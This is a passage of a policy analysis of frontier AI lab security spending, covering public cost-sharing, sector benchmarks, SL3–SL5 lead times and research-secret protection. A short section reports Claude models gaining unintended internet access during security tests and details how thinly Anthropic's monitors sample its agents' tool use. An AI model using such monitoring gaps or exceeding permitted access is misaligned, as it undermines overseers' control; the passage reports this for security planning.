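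If lab security is a national responsibility, as Feldman and colleagues argue, the case for public money is stronger. But a theft would also cost the lab a great deal, and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for protection the lab would have bought anyway. A sensible division would require labs to pay for established controls, such as those at SL3, and the government to pay for untested SL5 technology and defences only a state can provide.

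### What can go wrong

Compliance can displace real security. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may just tick the boxes and assume they are safe. Rules that set goals allow more judgement, but they require skilled inspectors and make it easier for labs to underinvest. A mix is probably best, with fixed rules for basics such as login protection and goals for harder problems such as insiders.

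Fixed costs also favour large companies. A compliance programme that costs $100 million a year is 2% of a $5 billion budget but 20% of a $500 million one. Many small companies report that security rules keep them out of defence work. Applying the rules only above a threshold of training computation would spare most start-ups, but it could still discourage a smaller lab from crossing the threshold. Strict rules could also help foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

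State involvement can also do harm. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action in June 2026 took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the flaws behind the action minor, and that dozens of security executives defended the disputed ability as normal for a model that writes secure code. Companies were using the same models to find flaws in their own software, so the shutdown also hurt defenders.

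Government secrecy makes it harder for a lab to budget for security, because the lab can't plan for rules it hasn't seen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October 2026, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) argues that officials can invoke "cybersecurity" instead of reasoning through hard policy choices.

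Agencies can also use contracts for purposes unrelated to theft. CFR reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A lab that had spent heavily to meet the government's security conditions could therefore lose the contracts it expected to cover the cost.

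## What AI labs spend, compared with other sectors

A board that cannot estimate the cost of a theft, or how much risk the next dollar would remove, can still compare its security budget with those of similar organisations. Such benchmarks are popular because they are simple, but they are harder to apply to AI labs. Labs' computing bills are so large that the same security budget can look generous or tiny depending on whether the comparison includes them.

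### What outsiders can learn about the labs

Anthropic assigned 5.2% of its employees to security and related work under ASL-3, or 52 of every 1,000. Assuming each costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, that comes to $26 million a year per 1,000 employees. This estimate covers only staff costs, not equipment, outside testers, guards or the computing power that security controls use.

The share is close to the 5% that RAND recommends at SL3, although "security and related work" could include people RAND would not count. Ranking the labs would also require figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta that count the same jobs.

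Since 2023, US securities rules have required listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risk and to report serious incidents, but not to state what they spend on security. Even if Google's parent company or Meta published a total, it would cover advertising, consumer accounts and much else besides AI models. Job advertisements show which skills a lab wants, but not how many security staff it already has.

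Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between how the labs describe the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. Her experience is a reason to take her criticism seriously, but readers cannot check it against a budget because the article gives no dollar figure for either Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Surveys, banks and nuclear weapons sites

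The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search survey security chiefs every year about their budgets. Security took an average of 10.9% of the IT budget in the 2025 survey, down from 13.2% in the 2024 survey. Security spending was 0.69% of revenue in the 2024 survey. The security chiefs report their own figures and choose whether to take part, so some of the change between surveys may come from a different mix of companies.

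Two large banks have given dollar figures. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it in some way. The spending was about 0.5% of the bank's revenue and 5% of its technology budget. Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America, said in 2021 that his bank spent over $1 billion a year, or about 1.1% of revenue. Both figures are several years old, and neither man said exactly what his figure included.

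US nuclear weapons sites face threats more like those facing AI labs, since they guard a few extremely valuable things against states and insiders. For 2023, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs them, asked Congress for about $882 million for physical security, including guards, barriers and staff vetting. That was 5.4% of its $16.5 billion request for weapons work. Adding its separate request for IT and cybersecurity would raise the share to 8%, but that request also covered ordinary computer systems.

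| Benchmark | Year | Share | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico survey | 2025 | 10.9% of IT budget | Security chiefs' own answers |
| IANS and Artico survey | 2024 | 0.69% of revenue | Security chiefs' own answers |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2019 | About 0.5% of revenue | Chief executive's letter, divided by revenue |
| Bank of America | 2021 | About 1.1% of revenue | Chief executive's statement, divided by revenue |
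| US nuclear weapons sites | 2023 | 5.4% of weapons budget, physical security only | Budget request to Congress |

The rows measure different things. A security chief's budget often leaves out guards and background checks, which other departments pay for, while guards are a large part of the nuclear figure. Banks also spend much of their security money on protecting millions of customer accounts from fraud and intrusion, which has little to do with preventing the theft of one large file.

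Comparing security staff as a share of the workforce has the same weakness. JPmorgan's 3,000 security staff were a little over 1% of its workforce, compared with 5.2% at Anthropic. A bank also employs many people in branches and call centres, which lowers its percentage, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how seriously each company took security.

### The denominator problem

A hypothetical lab spends $30 billion a year on computing and $5 billion on everything else, including $400 million on security. Security is therefore 1.1% of total spending, or 8% if computing is excluded. Both figures are correct, so critics could cite the first to argue that the lab spends too little on security, and managers could cite the second to defend the budget.

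The first number, security's share of total spending, also changes with the computing bill, even if nothing about security changes. If the lab doubled its computing bill to $60 billion, security would fall to 0.6% of the total, although it would still be 8% of spending outside computing. If the lab ran short of chips and spent only $15 billion on computing, security's share of the total would rise to 2%.

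Using a benchmark from another sector makes the problem worse, because the lab has to decide whether its AI chips belong in the "IT budget" or the "programme budget". Suppose the lab has revenue of $20 billion and, apart from the chips, spends $1 billion on ordinary IT, such as laptops and office software.

| Benchmark applied to the invented lab | Budget if computing counts | Budget if it does not |
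|---|---|---|
| 10.9% of IT budget | $3.4 billion | $109 million |
| 5.4% of programme budget | $1.9 billion | $270 million |
| 0.69% of revenue | $138 million | $138 million |

The actual budget of $400 million is nearly four times one of these figures and less than an eighth of another. Setting the budget as a share of revenue avoids the question of how to treat computing, but it would give almost no security budget to a young lab with a dangerous model and few customers. A lab whose sales doubled while its security spending stayed the same would also appear to have halved its effort.

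The figure for security spending is uncertain too. Suppose the lab splits its computing equally between training models and running them, and uses confidential computing for both. At the overheads that Asad and Grunseid measured on NVIDIA's B200 chips, it would lose between $1.65 billion and $2.4 billion of computing a year. If the lab counted that loss as security spending, its security total would rise from $400 million to between $2 billion and $2.8 billion, or 6 to 8% of all its spending. If it left the loss in its computing budget, security's share would stay at 1.1%.

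### Ratios that inform a decision

A spending ratio is most useful when the cost of a control grows with the number it is divided by. Hardware keys, laptop updates and background checks cost more with every employee, so spending per employee is a reasonable way to compare them between companies. Guards and locked rooms cost more with every site, and confidential computing costs more with every chip that uses it. A lab can compare its spending on each group of controls with that of a suitable organization, such as a bank for logins or a nuclear site for guards, without having to find a single percentage for the whole company.

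A lab's total computing bill is a poor denominator for most of these costs. A lab that doubles the number of chips in one guarded building does not need twice as many guards. But if it rents the extra chips from four new suppliers, it has four more organisations to check and probably more copies of the weights to protect. The extra work depends more on how many sites and suppliers hold weights than on the size of the computing bill.

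Spending per dollar of value at risk is a measure closer to the budget's purpose. If the invented lab would lose $20 billion if everything were stolen, it spends 2 cents to protect each dollar. Breaking this figure down by model is more informative. Suppose the newest model accounts for $18 billion of that loss and $200 million of the security spending, while older models account for $2 billion of the loss and the other $200 million of spending. The lab then spends about 1 cent per dollar on the new model and 10 cents on the older ones. It may have a good reason, such as a risk that a thief could reach the new model through the older systems, but it should have to explain the difference.

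Security spending as a share of revenue can stay the same while the value of what a lab has to protect rises, as happened on 2 December 2026. That day the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that US authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Even so, a foreign agency that wanted to read encrypted messages now had a new reason to break into a lab.

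Value at risk is hard to estimate, and the ratio of security spending to value at risk is still an average. A lab could spend 2 cents per dollar at risk on excellent controls or on useless ones. Economic models of security spending instead estimate how much risk the next dollar would remove, which cannot be read from any spending benchmark.

### The December 2026 reviews

Whatever the labs spend on security, their defences probably wouldn't stop a state, according to people who have assessed them. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 and found both highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's.

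Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security practices. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against China. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting what employees can access. These measures could also slow model development. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise with the labs.

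Neuberger put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The two positions are reasonably compatible, since labs can buy some of the missing controls but not classified warnings.

Several other outlets carried the same placing, but they add little independent support. The Greek account *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) also relies on the *Financial Times* and its two unnamed sources. Reuters could not independently verify the report. It is also somewhat unclear who conducted the assessments. Anthropic said that RAND did, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standard behind them.

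Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. Outside reviewers cannot easily check whether an egress limit works, how many copies of the weights exist, or whether approvers read the requests they approve. They might miss good controls that the company keeps secret, but also a forgotten server or a careless approver. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but doesn't show that it is too low.

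Other assessments agree with this placing. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. It cites a hacker's reported break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, which exposed private information about the company's technology. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had talked to insiders at several leading labs and found very weak protection against espionage at some of them.

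### Anthropic's own assessment

The best evidence that Anthropic is not ready for state attackers is its own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the second in a series in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in the report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards still did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-days, although the company had developed much more capable models since Claude Opus 4.

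Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, and it can see the internal systems that it says RAND could not see. Its admission also supports the disputed rating, because SL3 covers the insiders whom Anthropic excludes.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar, and that it is investing heavily to get there. It gave three reasons why the task may become harder, which ai.rud.is summarises:

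- New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others, so attackers have more places to try.
- AI models are improving faster than defences are, which helps skilled attackers.
- As Anthropic closes legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

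If these trends continue, a constant budget will buy less protection each year. For example, if the invented lab spread its $400 million evenly over four sites and then opened four more, it would have $50 million for each site instead of $100 million. A budget that grew with revenue might keep up, but only by coincidence.

The August report is still Anthropic's account of itself. According to thezvi, it covers events up to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but did not.

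### Failures that a budget does not reveal

Some instructive security failures in 2026 had little to do with the size of a budget. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. A test environment run by another company was misconfigured and gave the models internet access. thezvi reports that the models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

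Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but a thief also needs an open, unmonitored connection. Correcting the setting would have cost very little. A lab could double its security budget and still make the same mistake if nobody had the job of checking its suppliers' test environments.

The share of activity that a lab monitors can be more informative than the amount it spends, as Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems shows. According to ai.rud.is, the company's automated monitors examine all of some kinds of output from common coding agents and 25% of those agents' most consequential actions. They examine only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, which is where the cyber incidents happened.

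If a monitor picks 0.2% of requests at random, it has an 18% chance of examining at least one request in a harmful sequence of 100. If it picks 25%, the chance is practically 100%. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the monitor may examine a request without recognising a problem. A board that saw only the monitoring budget couldn't tell which sampling rate the lab used.

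Outside testing can reveal specific problems for a lab to fix, at very little cost compared with its security budget. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

High spending does not guarantee security, as a break-in at a US nuclear site showed. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. The plant had guards, cameras and alarms, and belonged to a programme that spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security.

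### What a benchmark can justify

Comparisons with other sectors are most useful for ordinary controls that banks and AI labs both need, such as secure logins, updated laptops and staff who can investigate an alert. For these, a large bank's spending per employee can serve as a minimum. If a lab spends much less, that is a warning sign, and the lab should investigate and be able to explain why. Its systems may be newer and simpler, or it may have been hiring researchers faster than security engineers.

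RAND's staffing recommendation works in the same way. A lab with 2,000 employees and 30 security staff is far below the 100 (5%) that RAND recommends at SL3, and so small a team probably could not run all the controls. But meeting the recommendation does not show that a lab has reached SL3. Anthropic reported that slightly more than 5% of its staff work on security, and the December reviews still placed it at or just below SL3.

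Comparing labs with one another gives an even weaker standard. If every leading lab is at about SL3, state hackers can probably steal from a lab that matches the average. Each lab can truthfully tell its board that it spends as much as its rivals, even if the average never rises.

A security budget set as a percentage of revenue or spending is unrelated to the size of the threat from states. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, but one has $1 billion in revenue and the other $50 billion. At 0.69% of revenue, the first would spend $6.9 million on security and the second $345 million. A foreign agency would want either model just as much, and RAND's ceiling for a top-priority operation is $1 billion in both cases. The smaller lab can't defend itself against such an operation with $6.9 million, even though that is a normal amount for a company of its size.

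## Which security work has to start first

Even a lab that can afford strong protection may not get it in time, because some controls have a long lead time, the time between deciding on a control and having it work. A lab can hand out hardware security keys in a few weeks, but a shielded building or a chip with new security features takes years. The lab may therefore have to start the slowest controls before it knows whether it will need them, and before it has finished cheaper ones that stop more attacks per dollar.

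### What money can and cannot speed up

Published estimates of how long SL5 would take range from about two to five years. Nevo proposes a national programme of two to three years. According to ailabwatch, finishing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, though it bases this on conversations with security specialists. SecurityWeek, reporting on RAND's study in 2024, said the necessary measures could take five years and gave the example of hardware that keeps weights encrypted and decrypts them only for processing.

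The table separates the main kinds of slow work. The durations for buildings and chips come from Thiergart and colleagues, and the last two columns are judgements.

| Work | Lead time | What more money can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings | Years | Add construction crews or buy a half-finished site | Fit full shielding to a finished building at short notice |
| AI chips | Years | Fund design work and promise a large order | Change a chip whose design has gone to the factory |
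| Suppliers | Not stated | Pay for audits and a second source | Quickly create a rival to a company that has none |
| Staff vetting | Not stated | Hire more investigators | Give a company a government's legal powers |
| Security team | Not stated | Raise salaries and hire contractors | Replace years of experience with state attacks |

If these jobs run at the same time, they take as long as the slowest one. Suppose chips take 30 months, a building 24, supplier changes 18 and vetting 12. They would take seven years one after another, but only 30 months at the same time. Paying to finish the building six months early would not shorten the total, because the chips would still arrive in month 30.

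Chips are a likely bottleneck. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the links between them and resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a lab that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence their design.

A lab may be able to replace this slow job with a faster one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only bundles of chip instructions that the lab has checked for leaks, separately and in combination. A lab can do this without the chip maker's help and speed it up by hiring engineers, but it may make the software more complicated. This approach also wouldn't add physical tamper resistance.

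Staff vetting can delay the use of a finished building. The draft standard requires two people with the highest private clearance in every protected area at all times. If it takes five people to fill one post around the clock, each area needs about ten cleared people, and four areas need about 40. The lab has to repeat each person's checks every 13 months.

Thiergart warned in 2025 that labs had no time to bring their supply chains onshore or to work only with US citizens. Plans for SL5 therefore need other controls to offset the risks of using foreign suppliers and to vet foreign staff.

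### RAND's sequencing rule

RAND advises bringing one security level to maturity before paying for the next. This makes sense partly because many higher-level controls depend on lower-level ones. For example, an isolated network does little to protect the weights if a researcher still has a copy on a laptop.

The exception is a lab that needs to pass through several levels within a few years. RAND tells such a lab to identify the higher-level controls that it can't finish quickly and start them alongside the lower-level work. A lab at SL3 that expects to need SL5 in three years should talk to chip makers now, but it can wait to buy an SL5 control that takes three months to install.

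Anthropic had planned to finish an inventory of the components needed for isolated networks, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May 2026. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past safety targets, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could harden its existing systems, which it judged would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

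Putting the basics first follows RAND's general advice. If the network is finished too late, the money spent on it could have gone to protection that would have been ready in time, though the network can still protect later models. If all the other work was waiting on the study, moving the study's deadline also moved the network's completion by four and a half months.

By October Anthropic had built a prototype, examined the systems with the longest lead times and started using some of the controls. It had not focused on matching physical security, which is among the slowest work, but that month it added a goal for data-centre physical security as its own building programme grew. The timing matters because shielding is easiest to include while a building is still being designed.

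### The SL5 Standard as a plan

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is essentially a list of what to start first. The task force published version 0.1 in March 2026, and the web edition, updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten categories. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that need years of planning, such as those for buildings, hardware and staff. They left many other necessary controls for later versions, so a lab that met all 43 would still not have reached SL5.

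The draft adds to a catalogue of security controls that the US government publishes, so a lab that uses the catalogue can see what would change. It is meant mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect much of a model's value at that stage to come from research inside the lab rather than from customers, so isolation would cost less revenue than it would today.

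The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch on SL5 within six months of a decision, or within three to six months according to its mission page at the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped for readiness within three years, so readiness in 2029 would be a delay of several months or more. The group is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

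Several unanswered questions affect what a lab can safely order now. *Open Questions* includes these:

- Will suitable AI chips be available in time?
- Do the most sensitive systems need their own rack, their own room or their own building?
- Can separate protected areas share power, cooling and fire suppression?
- How should a lab screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices?

The question about separation comes first, because an architect can't design the building without an answer. A lab wastes money if it builds a separate building when a locked rack would have been enough, and it may have to rebuild if it chooses the rack and needed the building. A few months of design work and testing could prevent either mistake for a small fraction of the cost of construction.

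Government guidance doesn't yet fill these gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data-centre security in 2026 and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the draft is voluntary but could later enter government contracts. The draft covers access, management, computing and data storage, while NIST leaves the site, building, supply chain and staff to a related initiative.

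The work with the longest lead times, such as designing a secure building, has to start first. A lab that waits for final federal guidance before it begins the design could lose a year or more. It can reduce the risk of having to rebuild by basing the design on existing government rules for secure facilities, as the SL5 Standard does.

### What preparation is worth

A lab has SL5 optionality when it has prepared enough to switch quickly to SL5, the highest security level, but does not yet operate at it. As Nevo points out, preparing doesn't have to slow AI progress the way operating at SL5 would, but it does take engineers and money that the lab could use elsewhere.

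A hypothetical lab puts the probability that it will build a model needing SL5 at 30%. From the day that need arises until SL5 is working, the risk of theft is 2% a month, and a theft would cost $20 billion. An unprepared lab needs 36 months to reach SL5, while a prepared one needs six. If the need arises, the probability of theft before SL5 is working is

unprepared: 1 − 0.98³⁶ = 51.7%

prepared: 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

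Preparation therefore lowers the probability of theft by about 40 percentage points, which is worth $8.05 billion if the need arises. The probability of that need is 30%, so the expected value of preparing is about $2.4 billion.

The table changes only the monthly risk.

| Monthly risk of theft | Theft if unprepared | Theft if prepared | Value of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% | 3% | $0.8 billion |
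| 1% | 30% | 6% | $1.5 billion |
| 2% | 52% | 11% | $2.4 billion |
| 5% | 84% | 26% | $3.5 billion |
| 10% | 98% | 47% | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | Over 99% | 74% | $1.6 billion |

The value is greatest at a monthly risk of about 6%. Above that, a thief has a good chance of succeeding even within six months, so the lab should either look for a faster way to switch on SL5 or stop using the model until SL5 works.

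By the same calculation, at a monthly risk of theft of 2%, cutting the wait from 36 months to 35 is worth about $59 million, while cutting it from six months to five is worth about $108 million. The last months cut are worth more because, with a shorter wait, a thief is less likely to have stolen the weights already. A lab that pays for half of its preparation therefore gets less than half of the value.

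The $2.4 billion would not pay for the full-scale facilities that Nevo proposes, but it could pay for chip requirements, vetting, a pilot and perhaps a shielded section of a data centre the lab already planned to build. For the shielded section, only the extra cost of security counts. If a theft would cost society $100 billion, the same preparation is worth about $12 billion to society, which strengthens the case for sharing the cost.

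The example assumes the lab finishes preparing before the need arises and then uses SL5. If competition made the lab only 50% likely to switch SL5 on, the value of preparing would halve. Preparation also needs upkeep, because clearances expire and new chips may need more power or cooling than an older building can supply.

### Tests, forecasts and fixed dates

Many labs' safety policies require stronger security for a model that passes certain capability tests. Painter, the policy director at METR, helped develop this approach. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) argues that it lets people who disagree about the pace of AI agree on a plan, because a lab doesn't have to strengthen its security if the dangerous ability never appears. Painter has also seen such policies lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that poor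 security could one day delay their next model.

These policies can leave a lab too little time to prepare. In their strict version, a lab that isn't ready has to halt development until it is. If protection takes 36 months to build and a test detects the danger only on the day it appears, the lab would have to halt for three years. A lab with close competitors would probably lower its standard instead.

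Good tests are also getting harder to make. METR designed research tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours, and the AI models it tested did roughly as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected models to master eight-hour tasks soon. A test that every model passes can't show how close a model is to a higher threshold, so Painter suggests also looking at how much staff use AI in their research and at incident reports.

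Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how a trigger can fire late. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

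METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

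The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold by early November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, based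 on what it expected from future models.

METR's public review came nearly four months after the July models. If those models had crossed the early warning threshold, that delay would still have been short compared with the lead time of a secure building. If Anthropic had recognised the crossing in July 2026 and immediately started a 36-month programme, it would not have finished until July 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

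A lab can use forecasts to start the work earlier, but forecasts can also be wrong if the pace changes. The next table uses the hypothetical lab, which needs 30 months to prepare its controls and six months to switch them on.

| What starts the preparation | Months exposed | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| A test that detects the need four months late | 40 | 55% |
| A test that detects it on the day | 36 | 52% |
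| A warning 12 months ahead | 24 | 38% |
| A 30-month forecast, with progress twice as fast as expected | 21 | 35% |
| A correct 30-month forecast | 6 | 11% |

Even the wrong forecast does better than a perfect test, and the lab does not need a precise forecast to act. If preparation costs $1 billion, it pays for itself once the probability that it will be needed exceeds about 12%. The danger is that managers who want to postpone the spending can usually find a forecast that supports delay.

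Fixed dates are harder to reinterpret, and a lab can write them into contracts with builders and chip makers. But they don't adjust to new information, and a company can move them, as Anthropic did with its deadline for the network study. A lab can combine the three methods by starting slow work on fixed dates, using forecasts to decide how much of it to buy, and using tests to decide when to switch on SL5. It should also move the dates earlier if a test result is surprising.

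### What to leave until AI makes it cheaper

AI will make some security work much cheaper before labs need it done. ailabwatch therefore advises labs to focus on work that AI won't speed up much and work that prepares for automation.

Formal verification can probably wait. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program can't do certain things, such as read memory it isn't allowed to read. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. But in October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. The proofs cover specific properties, and none shows that a whole AI system is secure.

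Testing is getting faster too. Anthropic offers rewards for bypassing its biological weapons filters, and it compared an automated attack system with the people who compete for them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Testing a filter is different from testing defenses against weight theft, but both involve trying many attacks against software.

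Some security work should start now even if it will be cheaper later. Suppose verifying a program costs $20 million today and will cost $5 million in a year. If a theft would cost the lab $20 billion, saving $15 million justifies waiting only if verifying the program now would lower the coming year's risk of theft by less than 0.075 percentage points. A lab should therefore start verifying code that already protects its weights, unless attackers have easier ways in. It can wait to verify code for an isolated network that won't open for two years.

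The later automation depends on some preparation. An AI system can't prove that a program is safe until someone has defined what "safe" means for that program. It also needs a complete list of the code, reliable tests and a secure way for people to approve its changes. Anthropic's planned logs of its AI development, due by January 2027, are one example of this preparation.

AI will help less with work that depends on construction, factories, personal trust or new laws. If a building takes 24 months, four of them for design, and AI makes the design work ten times faster, the building still takes more than 20 months. AI can help an investigator read a job applicant's records, but the investigator still has to reach the applicant's former colleagues. AI can draft a contract, but a chip maker with many other customers may still reject the terms.

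### An example schedule

A hypothetical lab close to completing SL3 decides in January 2027 to be ready for SL5 by July 2029. The durations below are assumptions.

| Start | Finish | Work | Reason for starting then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 12 | Complete SL3, including the insider programme and removal of stray copies | Stops the most common attacks |
| Month 0 | Month 30 | Agree security features with chip makers, then test and install the chips | Slowest job |
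| Month 0 | Month 6 | Decide how separate the sensitive systems must be, and choose a site | Building design depends on it |
| Month 0 | Month 6 | Write vetting rules with lawyers and ask the government for help | New legal powers may take years |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | Build a shielded area inside a planned data centre | Hard to add later |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | Vet the first 20 people for that area | It can't open without them |
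| Month 6 | Month 18 | Run real research tasks on a small isolated network | Reveals lost productivity before the design is final |
| Month 12 | Month 24 | Add SL4 controls such as egress limits | Builds on SL3 |
| Month 18 | Month 30 | Use AI to rewrite, test and verify the isolated network's software | Cheaper than at the start, and not needed sooner |
| Month 24 | Month 30 | Let testers attack the finished area, and practise moving a model into it | Finds faults before an emergency |

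The lab can cancel cheaply at month 6, before it commits to construction. If a model needs SL5 at month 18, the lab will still need 12 months to prepare and up to six more to switch it on. If the risk of losing the weights is 2% a month, the lab would then have a 30% chance of losing them before SL5 works, compared with 52% if it had not started. If the new chips are late, the lab can open the area with current chips and run only instructions it has checked, accepting weaker protection against physical tampering until the new ones arrive.

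## Dividing the security budget between weights, research secrets and tampering

A lab that follows such a schedule could have well-protected weights by mid-2029 and still lose much of their value. A rival could hire the people who know how the lab trains its models, and a saboteur could alter a model without taking anything. The lab has to fund defences against these threats from the same budget as weight security.

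| | Weights | Research secrets | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Someone copies the file | Someone learns how the lab builds its models | Someone secretly changes a model, its training data or its code |
| Where the lab keeps it | A few servers | Code, documents, chat messages and people's heads | Data sources, training systems and stored models |
| What the attacker needs to benefit | Hardware to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train a new one | A reason to want the model to fail or misbehave |
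| Typical controls | Egress limits, central storage, confidential computing | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for staff | File fingerprints, joint approval of changes, data records |

A control that protects model weights can be useless for protecting research secrets or preventing tampering. If outbound traffic is limited to 13 kilobits per second, as in the earlier egress example, a thief would need 20 years to send out a one-terabyte model but about two seconds to send a page describing how the lab trained it. The limit also does nothing against someone who alters the model in place.

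### RAND's report on research secrets

In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call research secrets "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running models faster. Drawing on 20 experts, they list 44 attack vectors in the nine categories RAND had used for weights.

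Thirty-eight of the vectors come from the weights report. Most of the six new ones involve watching, listening or talking. The six include former employees, spies who steer casual conversations towards secrets, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and did so within 15 minutes in about half of all attempts.

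The experts judged several ways of stealing research secrets feasible even for OC1, including exposed logins, badly configured systems and former employees. For weights, they judged no attack based on recruiting or pressuring people feasible below OC3. Weights are harder to steal this way because a bribed engineer still has to get a huge file out of the building, while a former employee already knows the research ideas.

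RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five attacker tiers, and each includes the measures from the weight-security level with the same number. The main additions are compartments, which divide secrets so that nobody knows them all. RAND gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data.

| Level | How she gets her answer | What an attacker who takes over her account gets |
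|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the full recipe | The recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team for a summary | The summary and her own team's secrets |
| ISL3 | A colleague with access writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but the lab can trace a leaked copy |
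| ISL5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated buildings on a disk | The same, with no network link to the other team |

Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 removes the full recipe from her account and takes only a little of her colleagues' time. RAND considers many ISL2 measures cheap for the protection they give. It doesn't put a dollar figure on any level, but if stricter compartments took 5% of everyone's time at a lab with a $2 billion annual payroll, the lost time would cost $100 million a year.

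The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth their cost. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned soundproofed and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. Both sides generally accepted that the security was needed and expensive, so the dispute is mostly about how much the secrets are worth, which RAND leaves each lab to decide.

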